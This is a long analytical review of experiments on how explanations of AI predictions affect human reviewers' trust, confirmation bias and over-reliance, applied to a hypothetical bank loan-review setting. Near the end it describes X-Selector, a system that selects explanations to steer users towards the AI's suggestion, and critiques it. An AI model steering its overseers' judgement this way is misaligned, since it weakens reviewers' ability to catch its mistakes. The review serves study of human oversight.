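The bail experiment measured overall trust in a model, so it could not show whether people accept particular mistakes when the explanation matches their expectations. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) came closer to testing this, using short reading-comprehension tasks. Forty people first answered questions about a passage and justified their answers, either in writing or by highlighting words. Another 136 people then checked eight answers each, four of which were wrong.

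Some of these participants saw the human highlights. Others saw highlights computed for the language model BERT by one of two attribution methods, a highlight on the answer alone, a written explanation, or no explanation. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. They limited the machine highlights to the 15 top-scoring words, about as many as people had highlighted, because the full attribution maps looked scattered.

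Participants found the human highlights more helpful than either kind of machine highlight. Against integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, the difference was 1.2 points on a five-point scale. But the human highlights did not help people spot mistakes:

| Highlights shown | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| None | 79.2% |
| Conservative LRP, the other attribution method | 72.5% |
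| Human | 71.9% |
| Answer only | 71.7% |

These differences were not statistically significant (p = .28), but Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment, with 15 or 16 people in each group, was too small to rule out a real effect. They speculate that integrated gradients did best because its less helpful highlights made people check more carefully. Participants did take longer with those highlights, but they performed almost as well with none.

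Over-reliance was high overall, with participants accepting 48% of the wrong answers when the groups with written explanations are included. Those who reported more trust in the AI tended to judge fewer answers correctly (r = −0.38). Ratings of satisfaction with the explanations (r = −0.25) and of their helpfulness (r = −0.26) were also negatively correlated with accuracy. This is weaker evidence against trust than it seems, because half the answers were wrong and a suspicious person would therefore do well in this task whatever the explanation. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the correlation might be reversed.

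Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge a highlight by whether it marks the words they would have marked themselves, which they call "explanation confirmation bias". This is close to the comparison central to Yang and colleagues' theory. When Pafla's team looked over the machine highlights before the experiment, they noticed the bias in themselves, feeling pleased when the highlights matched their own choices and frustrated when they didn't. They also point out that participants rated human highlights as better than those from integrated gradients only when the answer was correct, which would make sense if people agree on the important words in those cases.

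They did not test this interpretation, which would have required knowing which words the participants themselves would have highlighted. The human highlights also accompanied human answers, while the machine highlights accompanied BERT's, so the groups differed in more than the highlights. Participants found a highlight on the answer alone about as helpful as the human highlights, so they may simply have liked finding the answer quickly.

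The mistakes are also dated because they came from BERT, which has about 335 million parameters and is tiny by 2026 standards. Current models make far fewer errors on passages this short, and the errors reviewers have to catch today are probably harder to see.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which presents a framework for testing visual explanations on people, uses the term "confirmation bias" in a different sense. In its agreement task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of the model's prediction and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Of the four explanation methods tested, GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to image patches from the training data. Each study had 50 participants.

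| Method and subject | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM, general objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, general objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that people tend to believe a prediction once it comes with an explanation, and they call this tendency confirmation bias. Their experiment does not show that anyone believed a prediction because the explanation matched their own reasons. Few participants would have had their own reasons for telling one bird species from another, and the researchers hid the names of the predicted classes to keep prior knowledge out of the task. Hiding the names also ruled out a comparison group without explanations, because its members would have had nothing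 to judge. Without that comparison, the table can't show how much of the belief came from the explanations, since some people may accept whatever a computer suggests.

One result counts slightly against the idea that people trust an explanation more when it matches their expectations. Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well a heat map covered the object in the photograph. If people had trusted heat maps for highlighting where they would have looked, there should have been some correlation, although the outline of a bird is only a rough guide to where a person would look.

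The explanations had done little to help participants spot errors, but participants still valued them. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Confidence among people who know the work

Loan officers already have opinions about loans, so experiments on professionals are more relevant to a bank than experiments on laypeople looking at birds. The most realistic experiment on professionals took place in a European public employment service between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors there assess whether a newly registered person is likely to stay unemployed for a year or more. A model rated each person's risk as low, medium or high. The counsellor could keep or change the rating, and then recorded their confidence in the final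 assessment on a scale from 1 to 5.

Counsellors at three job centres saw the model's prediction and six features chosen by their SHAP values, while counsellors at three other centres saw only the prediction. For a high-risk prediction, the display listed only features that raised the risk, and for a low-risk prediction, only features that lowered it, so it showed counsellors no evidence against the prediction.

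Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, used the results to test whether confidence rises when an explanation overlaps with what a counsellor already considers important. They worked out what counsellors considered important from their decisions, using a regression that keeps only the strongest predictors. Seven features stood out, among them age, receipt of a social integration subsidy and whether the last job had ended because a contract ran out. They then compared cases with at least four of these features among the six in the explanation with cases that had none:

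effect = (confidence with overlap − confidence without overlap, explanations shown) − (confidence with overlap − confidence without overlap, explanations hidden)

The second bracket matters because cases with a lot of overlap may be easier. Counsellors who saw no explanations handled the same kinds of cases, so subtracting their difference removes much of that problem. The remaining effect was 0.284 points. It shrank to 0.078 when the comparison cases could have one overlapping feature, and to 0.028 when they could have two.

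Confidence also tended to fall when an explanation had little or no overlap with the features the counsellors themselves considered important. The effect of an explanation on confidence therefore depended on its content, which is closer to confirmation bias as Nickerson described it than anything in the bird study.

The evidence has some weak points. The counsellors made their assessments after seeing the model's prediction, so the model may have partly shaped which features seemed important to them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this but assume that the final ratings are close to purely human judgment. They also calculated statistical significance by resampling individual cases, although the experiment randomly assigned whole job centres. There are only 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three, so a test that reshuffled centres could not have produced a one-sided p-value below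 0.05, yet they report values below 0.01. They do note that the effect grew with the amount of overlap, which a fixed difference between the centres would not easily explain.

This analysis also measured only confidence. Wan and colleagues argue that uneven confidence could do harm even if every prediction were accurate. A counsellor with one training place and two candidates at equally high risk might give the place to the candidate whose explanation she found more familiar. Wan and colleagues did not observe such a decision.

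Explanations may also affect what professionals believe after they no longer have access to the model. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this in *Expl(AI)ned*, using two experiments that paid participants for good decisions. In the first, 607 laypeople played an investment game in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who may not repay it. In the second, 153 people from the property industry estimated listing prices for real German apartments. Some participants worked without a model, some saw a model's predictions, and some saw predictions with feature attributions, from LIME in the game and from SHAP for the apartments.

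Bauer and colleagues used a design that separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of a prediction. They found that explanations changed how much weight participants gave to the available information and which features they believed matter. The changes in belief were asymmetric in the way confirmation bias would suggest. They report that misconceptions could persist and even accumulate, and that the changed beliefs carried over into decisions in related areas.

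In the study by Bauer and colleagues, confirmation bias concerns what people learn about apartments or other players, which differs from trusting a model because it seems to agree with them. In a bank, the two effects could reinforce each other. A loan officer who already gives too much weight to job tenure might see it highlighted every day, give it still more weight, and find next year's explanations more convincing because they match her strengthened belief. The study did not test this cycle, and a relevance filter would make it more likely by removing the features that might have interrupted it.

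### When an explanation contradicts the reviewer

The employment experiment gives a reason for caution about responding to these results by stressing whatever the reviewer does not expect. In a later analysis, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) used data from December 2021 on who had remained unemployed to check whether the counsellors' assessments had been right.

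The researchers looked for a feature that the model and the counsellors linked to risk in opposite ways, and found college education. Other things being equal, the model rated candidates who had been to college as higher risk. Counsellors tended to lower the model's rating for these candidates, which suggests that they associated college with lower risk.

The analysis covered 5,728 cases in which the model had predicted long-term unemployment. When the six listed features did not include college education, counsellors who saw explanations were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When the features did include it, the gap was about 14 points. For counsellors who saw no explanations, the researchers worked out which features the display would have listed. The contradiction was associated with a further loss of about 10 points in accuracy, with a standard error of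 3 points, though the comparison again involved only six centres.

Most of this further loss came from cases in which counsellors overrode the model. Counsellors who saw college education on the list seem to have become worse at choosing which predictions to override. In cases where the list would have included college education, counsellors who saw no explanation were about 16 points less accurate when they changed the prediction than when they kept it. The difference was about 27 points for those who saw it listed.

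Wan and colleagues explain the loss in terms of attention. A list of six features narrows what a counsellor looks at. If one of the six contradicts her beliefs, it stands out and draws her attention away from the others. She then overestimates its importance, which they call causal overattribution. Dealing with the contradiction also takes mental effort, which leaves her less for the rest of the case.

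Suppose a model rates a 58-year-old man as being at high risk of staying out of work because of his age, his degree, his departure from his last job by mutual agreement, and his social integration subsidy. His counsellor sees college education on the list, thinks it absurd that a degree should keep anyone out of work, and lowers the rating. She might have left it alone if she had properly considered his age and the subsidy. Similarly, if a bank marked the postcode in bright red, its reviewers might argue about the postcode and stop reading about the missed payments.

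This account is plausible and draws on older psychological research showing that conspicuous things influence people's judgments about causes. But nobody measured the counsellors' attention. They may have read the whole list carefully, decided that they couldn't trust a model that treated college so oddly, and discounted everything else it produced, which would also lead to poorly chosen overrides. An experimenter could tell the two accounts apart by tracking where counsellors look or asking them afterwards which other features they remember.

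The effect on confidence was less straightforward than the 2022 paper would suggest. Compared with other cases, seeing college education on the list raised counsellors' confidence by about 0.17 of a point when they kept the model's prediction and lowered it by about 0.16 when they changed it. A contradiction did not always make people less confident, and some may have felt more certain because they had considered an objection and rejected it.

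The two analyses also define agreement differently. In the 2022 analysis, a feature counted as overlapping if it appeared both in the explanation and among the features that influenced counsellors, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the rating. That paper lists college education as a feature that led counsellors to lower a rating, so it could count as a match in the 2022 analysis and a conflict in the 2024 one. Anyone who reports that an explanation "matched" a reviewer's reasons should say whether the direction matched too.

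The counsellors considered college education relevant, so it was not a model-only feature, but they disagreed with the model about the direction of its effect. A postcode raises a different objection, that the model should not use it at all. The employment experiment can't show whether that objection would draw attention away from other features as much as the disagreement over college education did.

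Whether a contradiction helps also depends on the reviewer's task. It made the counsellors worse at assessing individual people. Someone auditing the model, however, would want to know that it counted a degree against candidates, so the same entry on the list could be the most useful one to them.

An explanation that contradicts a reviewer's expectations would not always make individual decisions worse. Wan and colleagues note that counsellors sometimes know things the model does not, and a visible disagreement could then prompt a good correction. An organization can't tell in advance whether a disagreement will improve decisions or worsen them. In this study, the counsellors' view of college education seems to have led them to worse decisions, but many of the candidates were looking for work during the pandemic, so the pattern may not hold in other years.

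Wan and colleagues argue that counsellors should learn why the model might link college education to long-term unemployment, and that they need feedback on how their cases turned out. The counsellors in the experiment had received neither, so they could see that the model's output conflicted with their own judgment but had little basis for deciding which was right. The researchers do not recommend hiding this conflict.

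### How reviewers decide to override a model

The field experiment recorded decisions but not the thinking behind them. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) had 26 people think aloud while deciding whether to accept a model's predictions. One task was to judge salaries in the United States from a table of facts, and the other used text. Participants saw feature-based explanations, which were ordinary attributions, and example-based explanations, which showed two similar cases from the training data with the model's prediction and the correct answer for each.

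The researchers identified three ways in which people came to override a prediction:

- They had a strong view of the right answer, and the model disagreed with it.
- They had views about the features, and the explanation showed the model using a feature in a way that they thought discredited the prediction.
- They had a sense of what AI systems are bad at, and the case looked like one of those.

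Each gives a reviewer a chance to catch a mistake, and a display can affect them differently. In the loan case, the relevance filter interferes mainly with the second. The officer could still override the model if she had already decided that the applicant deserved the loan. But if she reads the highlighted debt and missed payments before forming a view, they may shape it, leaving her with less independent basis for questioning the prediction.

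Participants' use of the two kinds of explanation fits this concern. Feature-based explanations did not improve their decisions over working alone and led them to accept more wrong predictions. With example-based explanations, participants relied less on wrong predictions, and together with the model they did better than either could alone. Chen and colleagues think one reason is that examples disrupt people's own reasoning less. Examples also help people form new ideas about the features, and a pair of examples that the model got wrong, or that barely resemble the case, suggests the prediction may be unreliable.

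Participants had to talk through their reasoning as they went, and they seem to have engaged with the feature scores but still accepted too many wrong predictions. This result cannot easily be explained by people not reading explanations closely, which is a common explanation for over-reliance, especially in online tasks for small payments.

However, the study was small and its numerical results were exploratory. Its participants were also unusual in that almost three-quarters had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts with machine-learning tools. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which example-based explanations did worse than feature-based ones, so a bank that replaced highlights with similar cases might not solve the problem.

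### Separating a match from the mere presence of an explanation

To show that matching expectations causes over-reliance, an experiment needs to rule out that any explanation would have had the same effect. Most of these experiments lack either a record of what participants expected or a group that saw no explanation.

| Experiment | How the researchers established expectations | Group without explanations | What they measured |
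|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | asked beforehand | no | trust in the model |
| Pafla and colleagues | did not record them | yes | accuracy and ratings |
| Kim and colleagues | kept prior knowledge out | no | belief in predictions |
| Wan and colleagues (2022 and 2024) | inferred them from decisions | yes | confidence, then accuracy |
| Bauer and colleagues | asked about beliefs | yes | decisions and changes in belief |

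The employment experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of matching, because it compared overlapping and non-overlapping cases both with and without explanations. But the overlap depended on the candidate and was not randomly assigned, and candidates whose main features are also the counsellors' favourites may differ in other ways. Those differences might make explanations more helpful even without a matching effect, and the comparison with the other job centres would not remove them.

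The 2026 experiments by Bin Rawshan and colleagues and by Xuan and colleagues do not fill the gap, because neither compared explanations with participants' prior beliefs. The income experiment by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) varied the match between explanations and beliefs while keeping the predictions the same, but everyone in that comparison saw an explanation.

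## Selecting features by what reviewers consider relevant

The counsellors in the employment service did worse when an explanation listed a feature whose effect they disputed, which gives designers some reason to leave such features out. A simpler reason to omit features is that full attributions are noisy. In a film review, LIME may give weight to "this" or "to", and a reviewer reading past such words may miss the useful ones or stop reading explanations altogether. In 2023, Lai and colleagues cited several studies in which people found standard explanations distracting, slow or tiring to use.

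In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and related fields, and concluded that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. When explaining an event, they select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number and fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes. Miller also notes that cognitive biases influence this selection, so human practice is not necessarily a good model for a display meant to expose mistakes.

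People can still learn a lot from a well-chosen cause. In *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) had 298 people play a game in which they drew a ball from each of four urns and won or lost according to a hidden rule. The chance of drawing a coloured ball was 90% in urn A, 60% in B, 40% in C and 10% in D. A player won with a coloured ball from C, or with coloured balls from both A and D. Everyone saw the same ten draws and then predicted the result of all 16 possible combinations.

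One group saw only the results. Another group also read, after each draw, an explanation naming the cause that two psychological models predicted people would be most likely to pick. A third group read explanations naming other causes that had also contributed to the result. Converted into percentages, the regression results imply that a typical participant predicted about 75% of the combinations correctly without explanations, 81% with the causes people would pick, and 69% with the other causes, so the explanations naming other causes lowered accuracy even though they were true.

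The likely reason is that people choose causes in a regular way. They tend to name the most unusual cause when an outcome needed several together, and the most probable one when any of them would have been enough. A listener who shares these habits can work back from the named cause to the rule, but only if the explainer knows the rule and selects with it in mind. A filter based on the reviewer's opinions would highlight debt and missed payments regardless of what the loan model did with postcodes, so the reviewer could not work back from the highlights to the model. The urn game therefore supports selective explanation in general, but not selection by the listener's preferences.

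### Matching the selection to the reviewer's task

Lai and colleagues turned selection into a procedure that a designer can add to any feature attribution:

1. Choose a goal for the selection.
2. Decide whose views should guide it.
3. Collect those views on a small sample of cases.
4. Train a second model to predict the same people's views about features in new cases.
5. Change the display accordingly, by hiding the features that do not fit the goal, greying them out, or leaving the attribution intact and adding highlights to those that do.

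The goal can be relevance, which favours features the recipient thinks matter for her task; abnormality, which favours features that would surprise her; or changeability, which favours features someone could change. Lai and colleagues suggest a goal and a question for several common uses. The last column of the table applies their suggestions to the postcode in the loan case.

| User and task | Goal | Question to ask people | Would the postcode stand out? |
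|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer assessing an applicant | Relevance | How important is each feature for this applicant's risk? | Probably not |
| Auditor checking for bias | Relevance | Which features could make predictions unfair? | Yes |
| Engineer fixing a model | Abnormality | Which features should the model not use? | Yes, if someone objects to it |
| Analyst looking for new patterns | Abnormality | Which features are unfamiliar as predictors? | Perhaps |
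| Applicant hoping for a better result | Changeability | Which features could you change? | Only if moving house is realistic |

Selecting relevant features can have opposite effects depending on the question the reviewer is trying to answer. Lai and colleagues count protected attributes such as race as relevant for an auditor, along with features that may be correlated with them, and give zip code as an example. An auditor's relevance filter would put zip code at the top of the display, while a loan officer's would remove it. A bank that says its explanations show "the relevant features" therefore tells people little unless it also says what those features are relevant to.

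Lai and colleagues recommend relevance for loan officers because it makes explanations easier to use. This suits an officer who only has to judge the applicant, but many banks will also expect her to notice when the model has used something it shouldn't. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) discusses a loan example in which the user has to decide whether the model inappropriately used a protected feature such as gender. It suggests that any explanation that exposes every feature used in the decision may be enough for this task. An officer with both jobs needs that complete list as well as a short list of relevant features, or a single display that serves both purposes.

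Selecting abnormal features suits someone judging the model's reasoning, but it is harder to do because people cannot easily list in advance everything a model should ignore. Few would have thought to list the word "Posting" for a classifier of religious discussions, but Ribeiro and colleagues found that it was one of the shortcuts used. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest showing people the model's explanations and asking which parts look wrong, perhaps focusing on cases where the model made a mistake or disagreed with the person. An analyst looking for new knowledge must also check whether a surprising feature is a discovery or an error.

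Whether a feature can be changed matters mostly to applicants. Someone refused a loan can apply for credit less often but may be unable to earn much more, so an explanation meant to help her should emphasize how often she applies for credit. What people can change varies, and Lai and colleagues doubt that a group's answers would serve an individual well. A reviewer would need features selected this way mainly when telling an applicant what to do next. They would be a poor basis for checking the decision, because a feature's influence on the model doesn't depend on how easily an applicant can change it.

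### Whose views to collect, and how

A designer can ask each reviewer which features she considers relevant, ask a panel of similar people, or ask experts. A filter based on each reviewer's own answers takes time to set up, and reviewers with little time or expertise may end up with a worse one. A panel spares them the work, but its members have to represent the people who will use the display. Lai and colleagues warn that the choice of whom to ask can introduce its own biases, and they say designers should test it for each use.

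A personal filter also risks confirmation bias, because it shows a reviewer explanations that match her own beliefs, including the mistaken ones. A panel's majority vote would remove opinions that only she holds, but it would preserve any belief the whole department shares. If nobody in the bank thinks postcodes matter, the panel will remove the postcode from the explanation as reliably as she would.

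There are also different ways to ask people which features matter. With *open choice*, people look at a case and pick the parts they consider important. With *critique*, they look at the features the model used and say whether each one should count. Lai and colleagues prefer either method to asking for exact weights, because people rarely reason in numbers. They also recommend using real cases, because people find it easier to express their views about examples.

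Critique is quicker and covers features that people would not think of themselves. But it shows people the model's explanation before they have stated their own views, which may influence those views. The employment experiment had a similar problem. A designer who wants to know what reviewers believed beforehand should use open choice, even if the answers are less complete.

### A relevance filter for film reviews

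Lai and colleagues built one version of their framework and tested it on people. Participants decided whether a film review was positive or negative, with advice from a classifier based on BERT, the same language model whose mistakes Pafla and colleagues used. Lai's team trained the classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make a reasonable number of errors. It classified 85.2% of unseen reviews correctly, while the best models of the time reached almost 95%.

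LIME scored the words in each review, and the display highlighted the ten highest-scoring words. Blue marked words that pushed the classifier towards "positive" and red those that pushed it towards "negative", with darker shades for stronger effects. The highlights could include words of both colours, so participants could see some evidence against the prediction.

To learn what people considered relevant, the researchers chose ten sample reviews whose important words also appeared in many others. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. For a word *w* it has the form

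P(relevant | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + β · v_w)))

where *v_w* is a list of 100 numbers that represents the word, and *b* and β are weights learned from people's answers. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists of numbers. A person who marks "superb" as relevant therefore also raises the predicted relevance of "excellent", even if she never saw that word in the sample. This matters because each participant supplied only about 100 usable answers. In new reviews, the display kept LIME's colours on the words that the regression predicted she would find relevant and greyed out the rest of the ten.

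The regression also needed examples of irrelevant words. The researchers used randomly chosen words that people had not selected, because they found the words people had rejected in their critiques unreliable. People tended to reject a word that went against the review's overall sentiment, even when the display had coloured it correctly. Someone reading a negative review might reject "fun", although it is relevant to whether the writer liked the film.

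A bank could run into the same problem. An officer who thinks an application should fail may mark the applicant's savings as irrelevant because they count towards approval. A filter trained on such answers would remove evidence against the decision that officers expect. The bank could avoid some of this bias by asking officers separately whether a feature matters and which way it should count.

The regression treats each word the same way wherever it appears. This works tolerably for "masterpiece" but badly for "like", which can express approval or introduce a comparison. Loan features may depend even more on context, since a short job tenure means something different for a recent graduate than for a 50-year-old. Lai and colleagues expect tables with many columns to need more elaborate methods.

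### When participants set their own filters

In their first study, 118 people recruited online judged 20 new reviews each. The classifier misclassified half of them, because the researchers deliberately included extra mistakes to see how people handled them. One group saw LIME's original highlights. The other two groups first gave their views on the sample reviews, one by open choice and the other by critique, and then saw highlights filtered by their own answers.

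The filters had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09) or over-reliance (p = 0.06). The differences were mostly discouraging, since the open-choice group had the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance. Part of the explanation is that everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and the mistakes were concentrated in two of them. The filters reduced errors on those two but increased them on others.

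Members of the open-choice group also supplied fewer words, giving an average of 11.1 different words each, while people in the critique group approved an average of 51.9. The ten words the open-choice group gave most often included "masterpiece", "amazing" and "beautiful", and none was negative. The resulting filters often greyed out "best" and "like". In one positive review that the classifier had labelled negative, these filters left words such as "this" and "to" highlighted as evidence for the wrong label. The critique group's filters greyed these words out, and its members were less likely to accept the classifier's mistake.

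Critique did not produce a reliable filter either. Its top ten greyed-out words included "no", "not" and "bad". A regression that considers words one at a time may be expected to misjudge "not", whose importance depends on what follows it, but "bad" is clearly relevant to a film review. A relevance filter may remove features that a reviewer would have wanted to see, so the greyed-out words are worth keeping in view.

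Participants' opinions of the system improved more clearly than their decisions. Both groups with filters found the classifier more useful than the control group did, but they reported more mental effort, probably because of the extra work at the start. The critique group felt they understood the classifier better, and the open-choice group's result on this measure was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

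That last measure came from one questionnaire item, on which people rated how far they agreed that they had a good understanding of how the AI made predictions. Nobody tested whether they did. Psychologists have found that people's sense of having learned from an explanation is only weakly related to how much they have learned, so a cleaner-looking explanation could easily make people feel they understand the AI better when they don't.

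### When a panel set the filter

In the second study, participants did no preliminary work. The researchers instead trained a single filter for everyone, using the majority view of each word in the earlier critique group. They recruited 161 new people and divided them into four groups. Two groups judged the original 20 reviews, one with the filter and one without. The other two judged randomly selected reviews, half of which were again misclassified.

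On the random reviews, the filter raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.05). Participants worked at about the same speed with and without the filter and reported a similar workload.

On the original 20 reviews, the same filter produced no significant improvement, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the reviews being unrepresentative, which is plausible given how the mistakes had clustered. But the encouraging result comes from a single comparison between two groups of about 40 people, and three other comparisons by the same researchers did not reproduce it.

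The panel's filter made reviewers feel they understood the classifier better on both sets of reviews, including the set where their decisions did not improve. A team that evaluated its display by asking reviewers whether they understood the model would have approved the filter in both cases and missed the difference in decisions.

Perceived usefulness, by contrast, did not rise when the panel supplied the filter. Lai and colleagues infer that participants in the first study had valued giving their own input and controlling what the system showed them. That may be a good reason to consult reviewers, but it also means a bank could make its officers happier with a model by asking for their views, even if the resulting display didn't improve their decisions.

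The control groups in both studies saw LIME's original highlights, and no group saw predictions without explanations. The experiments therefore show that a filtered explanation can be better than an unfiltered one, but not that it is better than no explanation. The comparison with no explanation matters because earlier research on the same kind of task found that explanations could increase over-reliance.

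### Why greying out words helped

In the loan case, removing irrelevant features takes away the reviewer's best clue that something is wrong, but with film reviews, removing them seems to have helped people catch mistakes. One reason is that the words people considered relevant were more likely than the others to support the true label. When the filter greyed out the others, the share of highlighted words that supported the true label rose from 35.9% to 43.5% where the classifier was wrong, but only from 77.7% to 79.2% where it was right.

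A classifier trained on 200 reviews is bound to learn accidental associations, such as "this" with negative reviews. If such words had led it to a wrong answer, greying them out meant that a larger share of the remaining highlights supported the correct label. On average, most of the remaining highlights still supported the wrong label, so participants could not have been right every time just by counting colours. But the evidence for the wrong label looked weaker, which may have prompted some people to read the review more carefully.

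This result is compatible with the theorem by Chen, Feng and colleagues that an explanation derived only from a model cannot show whether the model has made a mistake. The filter added about 40 people's opinions about which words matter, which gave participants something like a crude second opinion.

The same mechanism helps the loan display, but the visible evidence still favours rejection. Features that favour rejection account for 2.00 of the 2.50 points of absolute attribution (80%) before filtering and 0.90 of 1.40 (64%) after. If the applicant should have got the loan, the filter has moved the visible evidence in the right direction, but it has also removed the entry that would have shown the officer why the model went wrong.

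The film display, however, left the greyed-out words visible. A participant who saw "this" in grey could tell that it had affected the prediction and that people had not considered it relevant. Lai and colleagues suggest that this contrast may itself have helped people detect errors. If so, deleting the words would remove some of the benefit, but the researchers did not test a version that hid them. They also did not test one that greyed out the same number of words at random, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from having fewer highlights to read.

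Participants also knew how to do the task. Any fluent English speaker has a good idea of which words express approval, which is also why the panel's opinions were useful. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filter would help if the panel knew little about the task, and they suggest using experts. Even experts may struggle with loans, because nobody knows at the time of the decision who will repay. If loan officers' beliefs about relevance are poor guides to repayment, a filter built from them could move the highlights away from the features that predict it.

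Neither study measured whether participants noticed how the classifier made its decisions. The researchers did not plant a shortcut and ask participants to find it, or ask them to predict what the classifier would do with a new review. A participant could have made better decisions with the filter without realizing that the classifier relied on the word "this". The studies therefore offer some support for using relevance filters to judge individual decisions, but not for using them to audit a model. The researchers also did not test the abnormality goal, which would suit an auditor looking for unexpected features.

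### What the gain would be with fewer mistakes

Half the predictions in these experiments were wrong, while the classifier normally misclassified 14.8% of reviews. The improvement of 7.2 percentage points is therefore larger than a similar team could expect in ordinary use. Readers can estimate the difference from the published figures.

Overall reliance, the share of all predictions that participants accepted, was 69.0% with the original explanations and 63.3% with the filter. Because half the predictions were correct, overall reliance is the average of two rates: how often people accepted correct predictions and how often they accepted wrong ones. Doubling it and subtracting the second rate gives the first:

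- original explanations: 2 × 69.0 − 44.4 = 93.6%
- filtered explanations: 2 × 63.3 − 31.5 = 95.1%

If a model is right with probability *p*, people accept its correct predictions at rate *a* and its wrong ones at rate *o*, and the task has only two possible answers, their accuracy with the model is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

Setting *p* to 0.5 gives the reported accuracies of 74.6% and 81.8%, which confirms that the figures are consistent. Other values of *p* give estimates for other models:

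| | Original explanations | Filtered explanations | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of predictions wrong, as tested | 74.6% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| 14.8% wrong, the classifier's usual rate | 88.0% | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| 5% wrong | 91.7% | 93.8% | 95.0% |

At the classifier's usual error rate, the filter's advantage falls to 3.2 points. In 100 reviews, the team would accept about 4.7 wrong predictions instead of 6.6, and reject about 4.2 correct ones instead of 5.5. About 1.3 of the 3.2 points come from the rise in acceptance of correct predictions, from 93.6% to 95.1%. Lai and colleagues did not report a separate test of that rise, and it could be due to chance. Without it, the advantage would be about 1.9 points.

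If the model were right 95% of the time, people would do worse than the model alone, with or without the filter. They would catch more than half of its few mistakes but reject a larger number of its correct predictions. By the same formula, people improve on the model only when its accuracy is below about 90% with the original explanations or 93% with the filter. The best film-review classifiers had already passed both thresholds when the study appeared in 2023.

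These estimates assume that the rates at which people accept correct and wrong predictions don't depend on how often the model fails, which may not be true. Participants saw a mistake in half the reviews, so they had good reason to become suspicious. With a better model, they would probably reject fewer correct predictions but also miss more errors, and the remaining errors may be harder to recognize. A bank should therefore measure both rates with its own reviewers and a realistic share of mistakes before using the formula. It may still want a person to check a very accurate model, perhaps because some mistakes cost far more than others, but the film-review results do not show that the check would improve overall accuracy.

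### Selecting for agreement, and what people say they prefer

Later work has explored other ways of selecting explanations but has not repeated these experiments. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) introduced X-Selector, which predicts how each possible explanation would affect the user's decision and then chooses explanations to steer the user towards the AI's suggestion. Lai and colleagues' filter, by contrast, selected highlights regardless of whether they favoured the AI's prediction.

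A preliminary experiment for that system compared two simpler rules. Showing only explanations for the AI's most probable answer worked better when the AI was highly accurate, and showing all the explanations worked better when it was less accurate. Results for X-Selector suggested that it could lead people to the recommended decision more strongly, and that it could outperform the first rule when the AI was accurate. This is unsurprising, since steering people towards a model's suggestions helps only to the extent that the suggestions are good. It is a poor rule for a reviewer whose job is to catch the bad ones, because the explanation would be most persuasive in the cases where she most needs to resist it.

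Not everyone wants a selective explanation. In a 2022 survey (Ahn et al., 2025, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*), 698 people each read about one imagined decision and ranked six written explanations of it. Overall, they gave the highest ratings to the explanation that listed all the causes. They found it harder to pick out the important information in this explanation, but felt it did more to help them understand the decision. The amount of information can't fully explain this preference, because another thorough explanation, which compared the person with similar people, came second to last for trust and usefulness.

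The complete explanation was less popular in the rejected loan scenario, where participants preferred to hear what would have changed the result, or how they differed from someone who got the loan. They were imagining themselves as applicants, so their preferences fit the changeability goal better than they fit a loan officer's needs.

When they explained their rankings, 135 of the 698 participants mentioned particular features. In the loan scenario they often named employment and income, and one wrote that "income matters". Ahn and colleagues infer that people favour explanations that fit their existing beliefs, especially about decisions that seem to need little specialist knowledge. The survey measured preferences and did not test whether anyone could recognize a wrong decision, but it gives designers a reason to be careful with satisfaction ratings. Five people in the loan scenario also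 objected to explanations that mentioned demographic details such as age or marital status. A bank could satisfy that objection by removing those details from its model, or by removing them only from the explanation.

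## Measuring overlap and deciding which cases to flag

A loan officer who sees the full attribution may still overlook the postcode. Before anyone opens the file, software can compare the features the model used with those that officers consider relevant, and flag the applications where the two sets differ. The software needs the attribution before any relevance filter is applied, and a record of what officers consider relevant.

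### Three scores for overlap

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare the set of features that mattered to the model, *S*, with the set that a person marked as important, *G*. For a photograph, *G* might be the pixels inside a box that someone drew around the object. They calculate three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- intersection over union = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- share of the human features that the model used = |G ∩ S| / |G|
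- share of the model's features that a person would use = |G ∩ S| / |S|

The numerator of each formula counts the features in both sets, and |G ∪ S| counts the features in at least one. Intersection over union is the strictest score, because it reaches 1 only when the sets are identical.

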